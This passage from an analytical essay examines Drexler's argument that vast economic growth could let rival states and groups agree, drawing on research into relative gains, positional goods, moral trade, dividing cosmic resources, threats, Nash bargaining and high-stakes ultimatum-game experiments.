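Drexler's argument concerns states and other organised groups, and people sometimes care more about rank when they act for a group. In the 1970s the psychologist Rupert Brown asked shop stewards representing toolroom workers in a British aircraft factory to choose between wage settlements. The toolroom workers earned slightly more than the production workers. The stewards preferred £67.30 a week for their own group, with production workers getting a pound less, to £69.30 with production workers getting a pound more. That preference implies a w of at least 0.5, although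 the stewards may also have thought that the lead would help them in later negotiations.

Psychologists call this kind of decision "Vladimir's choice". In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) had white American undergraduates divide resources between their own ethnic group and another. Students were more likely to sacrifice their own group's gains if they saw the groups as competitors or favoured hierarchy among groups. Once the researchers took these attitudes into account, the strength of a student's ethnic identity made no difference. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, Gershon and Fridman (2022) found that people would rather harm their own side than help an opposing one.

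Experiments on trade are more relevant to relations between states. The political scientist Diana Mutz and her colleagues asked 3,000 people about trade policies in which the United States gained and its partner lost, the partner gained and the United States lost, or both gained. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), Americans would not support a policy that brought the United States nothing, however much the partner gained. Many who saw trade as a contest rejected even the policy that benefited both countries.

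*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a milder result. Relative gains affected people's opinions on trade, but not when the other country stood to lose outright, even if it was a rival. Concern for the people who would lose seems to have offset the wish to be ahead. Perceived rivalry matters in most of these experiments, so w is probably not a fixed trait. The governments that most need an agreement may therefore be the ones whose citizens give rank the most weight.

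### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that people in rich societies increasingly compete for things they cannot produce more of. He contrasted the material economy, where output can keep rising, with a "positional economy" of goods and jobs that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or spoiled by crowding (quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). According to a summary of Hirsch in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

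In a narrower sense than Hirsch's, a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others, such as a watch that shows its wearer is rich. By contrast, the owner of a quiet lake house might enjoy it just as much if everyone had one, but the shore has room for only a few.

The difference matters because competition for the lake house can harm someone who feels no envy at all. Suppose A and B have equal incomes and each spend a quarter on renting land, which is fixed in supply. Total income then grows sixfold and B receives a tenth of it, so B's income rises by 20 per cent. Spending on land also grows sixfold, and rents rise with it, so B can afford only a fifth of the land it used to rent. If B's welfare is logarithmic in both land and other goods, with weights of one quarter and three quarters, B is worse off. B gains only if total income grows more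 than about 8.5-fold. If welfare depended only on other goods, anything more than fivefold would be enough.

With thousandfold growth, B still has only a fifth of its old land but has 200 times as much of everything else, which makes up for the loss many times over. Drexler's argument therefore holds if other goods can compensate for lost land. It is weaker for things with no good substitute, such as a holy site or the town where someone's family has always lived.

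American cities provide evidence that the rich can harm the poor in this way. Couture, Gaubert and colleagues (2021), in *Income Growth and the Distributional Effects of Urban Spatial Sorting*, fitted a model of where households live to data from the 100 largest metropolitan areas. As top incomes grew between 1990 and 2014, rich households moved into city centres, and developers replaced cheap neighbourhoods with expensive ones. Poorer tenants either paid more for amenities they didn't especially want or moved to the suburbs. In the model, these tenants lost 0.75 per cent of their welfare, after allowing for better parks and schools. Poor households that owned their homes gained from rising prices.

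The size of the harm depends on how easily supply can grow. Matlack and Vigdor (2006), in *Do Rising Tides Lift All Prices?*, used census data from 1970 to 2000 to study what happens to poor tenants when only other people's incomes rise. The tenants ended up with less living space in cities with few vacant homes, but may even have benefited where vacancies were plentiful. Couture and colleagues likewise found that allowing more building in city centres would reduce the loss to the poor. Much of the scarcity in housing therefore comes from rules that a government could change, and *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a blog post, calls Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. But the supply of some other goods, such as lakeshore land and a country's presidency, can't grow.

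Rules can at least change who bears the cost. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that competition for position imposes economic costs on bystanders, not only hurt feelings. For instance, if good schools are in expensive districts, parents have to match other families' spending on housing or accept a worse school. He proposes a charge like those on pollution. In the University of Ferrara document, Hirsch's son Donald considers giving everyone an equal allowance of a scarce good, such as road space in London, and letting people trade it. Anyone who sold their allowance would then profit from the higher price. A lottery or a fixed term of office can share out things that people should not be able to buy.

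### Power over others

Cleo's fear that Ada will run the village is about power over others, rather than rank or land. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that people object to others' wealth and security because "those tend to be used at our expense". He thought that if ranks stayed the same, preventing oppression would be harder than ending poverty.

Growth can make a risk of domination easier to accept. Suppose that A and B each hold 50 units, and that A would leave B with half a unit if it chose to dominate B. If the total grows tenfold and B gets a tenth, B has 100 units. With logarithmic utility, B is then better off than today only if the chance of domination is below 13 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold and B still gets a tenth, B could accept a chance of up to 53 per cent. But the chance itself may rise, because even after tenfold growth A would have 800 units more than B to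 spend on police, propaganda or weapons. And if domination meant death, perhaps no amount of wealth would make up for the risk.

Protection can remove this fear without making the parties equal. If courts, a free press or a right to leave reliably kept Ada from ruling Cleo, Cleo could stop worrying about Ada's wealth, even if she still disliked being poorer. States have no court above them, so Drexler relies on defensive weapons to protect them from each other.

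Protection doesn't help if Ada wants to rule Cleo, because the safer Cleo is, the less Ada gets of what she wants. More grain for both doesn't change that. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". An actor with this aim might still accept a settlement if it expects to lose a fight, but abundance would not give it a reason to share the others' goal.

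## Compromise between people with different moral aims

So far Ada, Bram and Cleo have wanted things for themselves, such as grain, rank and a plot by the lake, but people also want things for the world. Suppose Ada wants as many happy people as possible to exist, Bram wants everyone to stop killing animals for food, and Cleo wants the village to keep her grandparents' religion. A larger harvest would give all three more resources, but each would use them differently, and one might see another's use as a waste or even a crime. Whether they can still share a goal depends on how much each loses when the others get their way.

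### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends who disagree about ethics. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that modern meat production causes. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. He thinks animals have no moral standing, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. By giving up meat, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

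This is a moral trade, an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's moral view. Ord's definition is a little wider and covers any trade that a difference in moral views makes possible. It would include Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat, even if the stranger cared only about the money.

People who directly oppose each other can trade too. In Ord's second example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out, and both donors would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. They can also trade if they disagree somewhat about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the pair of gifts as much as $500 for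 their own campaign. They should then agree to the trade if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than a quarter as much to them as a dollar for their campaign.

In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic political donations in the US against Republican ones and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Vote swapping got further. In 2000, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could agree to vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might matter without lowering Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5 per cent to qualify him for federal funding.

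A moral trade requires an option that both sides prefer to having no deal. Usually each side gives up something that matters little to it and a lot to the other. Paul would have refused if he had found vegetarian food unbearable. Some people also have moral rules that they won't break whatever they are offered, which prevents some trades but not others.

According to Ord, the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating bacon at work, which Ord calls factual trust. The parties can often secure this with receipts, occasional checks or a deposit that a cheat would lose. Victoria also has to believe that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. This is much harder to establish, because no receipt can show what Paul would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself. Shoppers rarely face this problem, since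 nobody expects a greengrocer to give vegetables away. Partly for this reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains on the scale of ordinary trade.

### Why agreement on health and wealth may not last

People with very different moral views already cooperate on some things without having to bargain, because nearly all of them favour better health and higher incomes. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that this agreement would last once resources are abundant.

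Their main reason is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, while someone else may think a good life is one in which people get what they want. Both would cure malaria, but they may disagree once nobody is ill and technology can reshape minds. The hedonist may then favour lives of ever more intense pleasure, perhaps ending in uniform bliss with hardly any desires left. The other person may consider such a life almost worthless.

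Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, like two walkers who set out from the same place in different directions.

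This is conjecture about people far richer than anyone alive, and it may exaggerate how much of our agreement is about means. Most parents, for example, want their children to be healthy at least partly as an end in itself. But the argument still works if some agreement remains, as long as the wants people share are cheap to satisfy and most of a vast fortune goes to the wants they don't share.

There is some reason to expect people to become more generous as they grow richer. Once they have satisfied their needs for food, comfort and safety, they spend each further dollar on whichever want takes the most to satisfy. That could be charity, but it could also be a religion, a political cause, a monument to oneself or a collection of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires currently give away about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could earn, so great wealth doesn't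 reliably make people generous.

Such a shift would also weaken Drexler's argument about rivals. Suppose A has logarithmic utility until it is 100 times richer than today, and then spends any further wealth on a cause for which each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Its break-even risk falls to about 13 per cent when the total has grown 60-fold, but is back up to 37 per cent by the time the total has grown a thousandfold. If A's utility had stayed logarithmic, the risk at that point would be 8 per cent.

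### Dividing the galaxies

Values are linear if twice the resources are always twice as good. Total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example, since a second galaxy of happy people would add as much value as the first. Values are satiable if, beyond some point, more resources add very little value.

A group with satiable values and a group with linear ones can both get nearly everything they want. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, a society much like ours but with plenty for everyone and without the worst flaws. A smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, which number about 20 billion according to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that includes the essay. The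 utilitarians therefore give up only one part in 20 billion, and the majority gives up galaxies it had little use for. If the two groups split the galaxies evenly instead, the utilitarians would lose half of what they wanted and the majority would gain almost nothing.

Other differences could support similar deals. Some groups may want resources soon, for people alive today, while others don't mind waiting. Some may want habitable planets, and others the most beautiful regions of space. Some may also be more willing than others to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens might already occupy.

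Compromise may also be easier before people become rich. Someone who is not yet rich may gladly trade a claim on distant galaxies for lasting comfort and safety. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once she has both, her remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, develops the division into a general plan. Resources near Earth and near the present would go to local values, such as family life, friendship, weekend parties and the care of holy places, while distant galaxies and the far future would go to values that scale. The result would be a series of shells around the Earth, starting with a world like ours but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people would live for centuries or have mechanical bodies. In the outermost shells, matter would be arranged purely to produce as much as possible of whatever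 is good according to the scaling values.

The essay illustrates the gain with a small model. All the near resources are worth 100 points by local values and 1 point by scaling values, while all the distant resources are worth 1 point by local values and 100 by scaling values. If each side gets half of everything, each has 50.5 points. If the side with local values gets all the near resources and the side with scaling values gets all the distant ones, each has 100 points out of a possible 101.

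The plan rests on four assumptions, and the author puts a rough probability on each:

- Resources go to whoever values them most (75 per cent).
- Both kinds of value have similar influence when the division takes place (50 per cent).
- They still want different resources at that point (45 per cent).
- The division lasts (30 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, though the author calls the multiplication naive and says the estimate could easily shift.

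Even the first figure may be too high. The author expects markets, negotiation and even war to lead to the same division, because each side would fight hardest for what it valued most. One reader replied that a war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. That seems right, at least where one side is much stronger, since a victor with linear values would have no reason to stop at the edge of the Milky Way.

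The third assumption could fail even if people's tastes stay modest. An owner who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible is in effect telling it to compete for distant galaxies, even if everything he wants to buy would fit on one small planet. People who care about rank might want galaxies to outdo their neighbours. The fourth assumption could also fail, because the holders of scaling values would control nearly all the matter within reach. If they ever came to want the Earth as well, an old agreement might be its only protection, unless defence had become much easier than attack.

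Local values can also conflict with one another. At Jerusalem's Temple Mount, for example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make way for it. Offering either side distant galaxies would not resolve that conflict. Conflicts could also arise over the outer shells, because many groups could hold "values that scale" and each would want the same galaxies for a different purpose.

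### When both sides want as much as possible

Suppose A and B both have linear values and each wants to use every galaxy for its own purpose. An even split gives each side half of its maximum, and a coin toss for all the galaxies has the same expected value. If each galaxy is as useful to A as it is to B, they have nothing to gain by trading galaxies. They still share an interest in making the total larger and in not destroying it, but dividing it is zero-sum.

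People with different moral aims could compromise by creating what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which serve two moral views at once. For example, if one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both in this way.

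Let h be the fraction of each side's maximum that the hybrid achieves when all resources go into it. An even split gives each side half its maximum, and pooling gives each side h, so pooling is better only if h is above 0.5. If blissful sages achieve 90 per cent of what pure bliss would be worth to A and 90 per cent of what pure wisdom would be worth to B, pooling raises each side from 0.5 to 0.9. If they achieve only 30 per cent, both sides do better by keeping their resources separate.

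The threshold is the same when one side has more resources, but the deal is different. Suppose A holds 80 per cent of the resources, B holds 20 per cent, and h is 0.6. A would lose by pooling everything, since it would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, but both sides gain if they contribute equal amounts. If each puts in 0.2, the pool of 0.4 is worth 0.24 to each of them, so A ends up with 0.84 and B with 0.24.

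The hybrid may also suit one side better than the other. It is still worth making if the fractions it achieves of each side's maximum add up to more than 1. Suppose it achieves 0.9 of A's maximum and 0.3 of B's. B then needs to keep some resources for its own aim as compensation. If five eighths of the resources go into the hybrid and the rest to B's aim, each side gets about 0.56 of its maximum.

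Moorhouse and MacAskill expect h to be low for most pairs of linear views. On such a view, some particular arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. For a hedonist, it might be a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Using part of the cube to produce wisdom would leave less of it for bliss. If the best arrangement is also many times better than nearly all the others, as they think likely, a compromise that departs from it even slightly could lose most of the value.

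That reasoning is plausible for people who want only the most efficient arrangement. It is less convincing for people who want ever more of something broad, such as thriving communities, because many different arrangements would count. Hardly anyone today has thought about which kind of linear value they hold, if they hold one at all, so a numerical estimate of h would be rash.

### Why similar creeds may have less to trade

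Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with similar moral views can find it harder to compromise than people with different ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they have no hybrid good, a single thing that would serve both their aims. Annie and Claudia could share a forest with a temple in it.

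People with similar moral aims also tend to want the same resources. Suppose Annie and Claudia each own half of a country's buildings and half of its wilderness. Annie places nine tenths of the total value on the buildings, and Claudia places nine tenths on the wilderness. Each starts with half of the total value by her own measure. If Annie trades her wilderness for Claudia's buildings, each ends up with nine tenths. If Bob takes Claudia's place and values the buildings as highly as Annie does, no swap can benefit both him and Annie.

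All this depends on how Annie regards Bob's worship. If she thinks it is worthless or sinful, their shared belief in worship does not help them compromise. If she thinks his services are nearly as good as her own, as many Christians now think of other denominations, a country full of Bob's temples would already give her most of what she wants. So people with similar creeds may compromise very well or hardly at all, depending on how much they value practices close to their own.

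### Aims that reach into other people's territory

Separate territories suit people who want a place to live by their own standards, but they don't help people who object to a practice wherever it happens. An abolitionist would not have accepted slavery if it moved to another galaxy, and Bram won't be satisfied if the slaughterhouses merely leave the village.

Growth itself may be a loss for people with different moral aims. Suppose A and B each hold half of all resources, and A devotes its half to a practice B abhors. If B considers each unit of resources spent on the practice as bad as losing c units of its own, B's position is worth 0.5 − 0.5c, which is −0.5 when c is 2. If the total grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, B's position falls to −500. B would rather the expansion had never happened, even though its holdings are a thousand times larger.

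*Better Futures* describes even stricter views, which tally good and bad things separately, with each tally levelling off as it grows. Suppose that on such a view a utopia around a single star gets more than halfway to the most good there could be, and that bad things are treated the same way. A civilisation spread over ten billion trillion stars could then lose more than half of its value because of bad things around one of them.

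Moral trade is more promising here than separation, because it can get A to stop the practice rather than just move it elsewhere. Suppose A's resources would be worth 5 per cent less to A without the practice. If B hands over 3 per cent of the total resources in exchange for A giving up the practice, the value of A's position rises from 0.5 to just over 0.503, and B's rises from −0.5 to 0.47. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a similar trade, in which a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well.

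This works only if A doesn't care much about the practice. Replying to *Stratified Utopia*, a reader described one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. Each would consider the other's utopia worse than nothing. The author answered that people who object to wild nature usually care about suffering everywhere, so they should care far more about the distant galaxies than about the Earth. That may be true of most of them, but the author admitted to having no good answer for someone who can't accept any suffering on Earth.

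The essay also proposes firewalls that would keep people near the Earth from learning what goes on further out. These might protect someone who would find such knowledge disturbing, but they would not help someone who objects to the suffering itself. By her own standards, she would be just as wronged if she never learned of it.

People outside a bargain can have objections of this kind too. Ord notes that a moral trade may make the world worse according to someone who took no part in it. He expects trades that outsiders welcome to outnumber these, as long as people of all views take part. Voting could give objectors some protection, but it also lets a majority ban something it mildly dislikes even when a minority values it greatly.

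### The problem of threats

The more B hates a practice, the more B will pay A to stop it. This gives A a reason to start the practice, or to threaten to. Ord describes a mild version, in which someone with no concern for animals begins eating meat, hoping a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

This can make bargaining harmful. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 50 units, and Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals but Alice is indifferent to it. Without any dealings between them, Alice would gain nothing by mistreating animals, and Bob would have his 50. But if they negotiate and can make binding threats, Alice can commit to mistreating enough animals to make Bob worse off by the equivalent of 30 units unless he gives her 25. If he agrees, he is left with 25. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, his position is worth 20. He does better to agree, and in that sense agrees willingly,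 but both outcomes are worse for him than not bargaining.

An ordinary offer can't do this to him, because he could turn it down and keep what he had. Victoria's offer left Paul free to go on as before.

Threats can do great damage even if people seldom carry them out. In an example from *Better Futures*, carried-out threats use up 1 per cent of all resources, in the most harmful way possible. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the 100 units of harm outweigh the remaining 99 units of good, and the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

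Ord thinks bad incentives can't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in any area where they believed offers did more harm than good. That is a fair answer to the case of the man who eats meat and waits for someone to pay him, but it doesn't address Alice, who threatens Bob without waiting for an offer. Bob could adopt a policy of never paying, and if Alice were sure he would stick to it, she would have no reason to threaten him. If she doubted it, she might threaten him anyway, and Bob would then have to let the harm happen or give up his policy.

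Laws against threats are the obvious remedy. Most legal systems already punish blackmail and refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress, but they allow many other kinds of pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who say they haven't studied the problem in depth, doubt that everyone would accept a system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats, or that it would last. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. If Alice opens a factory farm because she likes cheap meat, Bob suffers exactly as he would if she had opened it to extract money from him, so a court would have to work out her motive.

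## How the gains are divided

Two parties can agree that growth would make them both richer and still disagree about which richer future to choose. Suppose A and B, who each held half of everything in the earlier model, instead start with 0.9 and 0.1. If the total grows from 1 to 1.5, both gain as long as A ends up with between 60 and 93 per cent of it. If the total grows to 1,000, both gain from any split that gives A between 0.09 and 99.99 per cent. Nearly every division is then an improvement for both, so Drexler's premise that a reasonable division is available looks safe, but A and B also have far more to argue over.

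Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines it as a situation in which all parties prefer any of several workable agreements to no agreement, but rank those agreements differently.

### What each side has if talks fail

The division A and B can expect depends largely on their disagreement point, which is what each would get if bargaining failed. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility, measured from the disagreement point.

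In this example, the new total is 1.5, utility is logarithmic, and both sides keep what they have now if they make no deal. If they divide the new total in the old proportions, A gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15. Each gains 0.41 (ln 1.5) in utility, and the product of their gains is 0.16. If A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.3, the gains are 0.29 and 1.10, and the product rises to 0.32. If A gets only 1.1, the product falls to 0.28. The product is highest when A gets about 80 per cent of the total, which is very close to the second division.

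Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The bargainers never settle on a division if another would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If their positions are identical, they get equal treatment. Removing an option they would not have chosen doesn't change the result, and neither does changing the scale used to measure either party's utility. Because of this last condition, the rule doesn't require anyone to compare A's satisfaction with B's. Doubling all of A's utility figures doubles every product, so the same division still has the largest product.

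The break-even risk from the earlier model gives a more concrete way to reach the same answer. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that whichever side is less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession, and John Harsanyi later showed that such concessions lead to Nash's solution. Suppose the total is 1,000, A demands 800 and B demands 500. A should hold out for 800, rather than accept the 500 that B's demand would leave, only if the chance of a breakdown is below 7 per cent. B, who would get 200 under A's proposal, can tolerate a chance of up to 11 per cent, so A concedes first.

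As the total grows, A's share under Nash's rule falls:

| Total | A's share | A's holdings (now 0.9) | B's holdings (now 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 64% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 59% | 59 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 565 | 435 |

With logarithmic utility, each side's share of the total is inversely proportional to its gain in utility. When the total is 1.5, B's gain in utility is about four times A's, so A gets about four times as much as B. When the total is 1,000, the gains in utility are 6.4 for A and 8.4 for B. Both gains are so large that A's head start hardly matters, and A gets only 1.3 times as much as B.

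The result is less egalitarian if utility flattens faster than a logarithm. With an index of relative risk aversion of 1.4, the figure from the US guidelines, A gets 66 per cent of the 1,000. With utility −1/x, it gets 75 per cent, and further growth would not reduce that share. On such a curve, nearly all the benefit of wealth comes from escaping poverty. B would fall back into poverty if the talks failed, so it won't risk failure for a larger share. Satiation therefore makes the poor side bargain more cautiously, even as it makes grabbing less attractive to the rich side.

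### When the strong side can grow alone

So far, neither side could grow without the other's agreement, so a failed negotiation left both where they are today. If each could instead grow 500-fold without a deal, failure would leave A with 450 and B with 50. A deal would still double the total, to 1,000. Under logarithmic utility, A's share would be 75 per cent, the same as when a deal took the total from 1 to 2, because Nash's rule depends only on what the deal adds.

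B does worse still if only A can grow alone.

| What A and B have if talks fail | A's share of 1,000 | B's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 57% | 435 |
| 450 and 50 | 75% | 245 |
| 450 and 0.1 | 91% | 93 |
| 900 and 0.1 | 98% | 17 |

In the third case, A ends up with slightly more than the 90 per cent share it started with, even though the total has grown a thousandfold. Such growth evens out the shares only if the stronger side needs the weaker side's consent to achieve it. A country that could automate its economy with its own chips, energy and factories would have little reason to offer its rival anything close to half.

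All four outcomes are still Pareto improvements and leave B at least 170 times richer. Someone who cares only about their own holdings might be delighted with any of them. But the choice between the first and the last determines whether B has nearly as much as A or less than a fiftieth as much.

Either side can also try to move the disagreement point. Suppose both sides would keep their present holdings if the talks failed. If A then prepares to wreck B's economy in the event of failure, leaving B with a hundredth of what it has now, A's share of the 1,000 rises from 57 to 66 per cent. If only B can make such a threat, A's share falls to 44 per cent. Both sides therefore have a reason to acquire the means to harm each other, even if neither wants to use them and a deal is certain.

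### What people accept from a stranger

Nash's solution describes ideal bargainers. Much of the evidence on real ones comes from the ultimatum game. Werner Güth and two of his students ran the first experiment with it and published the results in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money from the experimenter. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept the smallest possible amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

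People rarely play this way. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept, and that responders refuse most offers below 20 per cent. But in *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that most villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa accepted offers of zero. The villagers were much less willing to punish a stingy proposer than students at a university in Atlanta were.

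Proposers are generous partly because they fear that their offer will be refused. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, estimates the average offer at 43 per cent in 96 results from ultimatum games and 31 per cent in 144 results from dictator games. The right to refuse thus seems to raise the average offer by about 12 percentage points. The gap was about 18 points in the most developed countries and only about 6 in the least developed, mainly because players in poorer countries gave more in the dictator game. The sums are small, but the results fit the conclusion from Nash's rule that a weak party does better when its consent is needed.

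Drexler's argument depends on how people behave when the sums are very large. The meta-analysis found that the amount at stake had no significant effect on offers. But the players divided less than $12 in half of its ultimatum games, and never more than $700. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 experiments, by Oosterbeek and colleagues, found that larger sums led players to offer a smaller share of the total and to refuse fewer offers. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) surveyed the literature in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* and found no clear answer overall.

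Proposers in ultimatum games seldom make low offers, so researchers rarely see how responders react to them. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, dealt with this partly by having Slovak participants play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. The sum ranged from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. Responders refused 17 per cent of offers at the lowest stakes and 9 per cent at the highest. For offers of less than half the sum, refusals fell from 26 to 14 per cent. The stakes made no detectable difference in the first round, but proposers in the high-stakes games learned over time that they could offer less.

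### Dividing a year's pay

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested much larger stakes. They recruited 458 people in eight Indian villages, where a research budget could fund stakes that were very large relative to local pay. Each person played once, as proposer or responder. The sums to be divided ranged from 20 rupees, about an hour and a half's pay, to 20,000 rupees, close to a year's pay. To make sure that responders faced low offers, the researchers explained to proposers why a responder interested only in money would accept even a tiny share.

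The explanation worked. About 88 per cent of offers were below 30 per cent of the sum, and a fifth were below 10 per cent. Karagözoğlu and Urhan give these refusal rates for one version of the experiment:

| Sum to divide | Approximate value | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours' pay | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours' pay | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours' pay | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours' pay | 0% |

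As the stakes rose, responders became more likely to accept offers, even though proposers offered them a smaller share. The smaller shares were still worth much more money. A fifth of the smallest sum was worth about 20 minutes' work, and a fifth of the largest was worth two months' work.

The zero in the last row is uncertain. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports one refusal in 24 games at the highest stakes. It also reports a refusal rate of more than a quarter at the next-highest stakes, where people turned down part of a month's pay to deny a stranger the rest. The figures probably differ because the table covers only one version of the experiment. With one refusal in 24 games, the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

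Still, this is the best available test of the claim that large gains make people tolerate unequal shares, and it broadly supports the claim. This helps Drexler's case in one way, because quarrels over fairness are less likely to block an agreement if people will accept a small share of a very large gain. But Drexler also expects a party that tries to take most of the gains to meet resistance, and in this test the resistance nearly vanished. Proposers who knew this could safely keep most of the money. The earlier calculation for a thousandfold expansion also suggested that resistance would be unlikely, since B should fight only if it was fairly sure of winning.

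Large sums don't always bring agreement, though. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study by Goldreich and Pomorski of 1,246 online poker tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Once nine or fewer players remained, any of them could propose dividing the prizes instead of playing on. Players made proposals in about two thirds of the tournaments, and more than half of those attempts failed. The size of the prize pool had very little effect. This may be because, unlike in the Indian villages, several people had to agree and a player who refused could still win by playing on.

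### What a windfall between strangers leaves out

In the ultimatum game, the money comes from an experimenter, and neither player has done anything to produce it. Claims about who earned the money can change what people think is fair. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and then offered about a third of the money instead of half. In another experiment, proposers who had won their role in a general-knowledge quiz also offered less. A country that built the AI systems behind a boom would presumably feel entitled to most of the proceeds, while its rival might point to the scientists, minerals and markets it had supplied.

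Responders in the Indian villages also knew exactly how much money was being divided. In an experiment by Straub and Murnighan, 29 of 45 people said they would accept one cent when they didn't know the size of the sum, but only 11 would when they knew it. Nobody knows how large an AI-driven expansion would be, so a government that expects little growth might agree to a share it later considers insulting, and then try to reopen the deal.

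Most importantly, the game ends after one decision. A villager who accepts a tenth of a year's pay goes home richer, and the stranger who keeps the rest gains no power over her. But a state that accepts a tenth must then live beside a neighbour with nine times its resources, and it may fear that accepting a poor deal now will invite worse ones later. So a state has reasons besides pride or status to refuse an offer that a villager would sensibly take. Governments also answer to parties, armies and voters, who may judge a deal differently from its negotiators.

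### States that agree on the goal and fight over the terms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how countries have governed broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and the observation of other countries from space. He concluded that their main difficulty was disagreement about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes, rather than a failure to notice or secure mutual gains. He attributed the results to the countries' interests and relative power.

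States made no joint rules for radio broadcasting or observation from space, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did make rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the division alone, and those rules changed when the balance of power shifted. This pattern resembles what Nash's rule predicts when a strong side doesn't need consent.

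Fearon argues that in nearly every attempt at international cooperation, states first have to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. Many scholars had concentrated on enforcement and found that a long future helps, because a state that expects to deal with another for decades would lose the benefits of later cooperation if it cheated today. Fearon accepts this but points out that a long future also makes better terms more valuable, which gives each side more reason to hold out for them.

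Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 a year in total, and A could accept 40 a year now or refuse for a year in the hope of getting 60. By refusing, A loses 40 in the first year. If the other side then gives in, A gets an extra 20 in every remaining year, and if not, A settles for 40 a year. Over five years, including the year of delay, A should hold out only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other side will give in. Over 21 years, a 10 per cent chance is enough, and over 101 years, 2 per cent. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may hold out.

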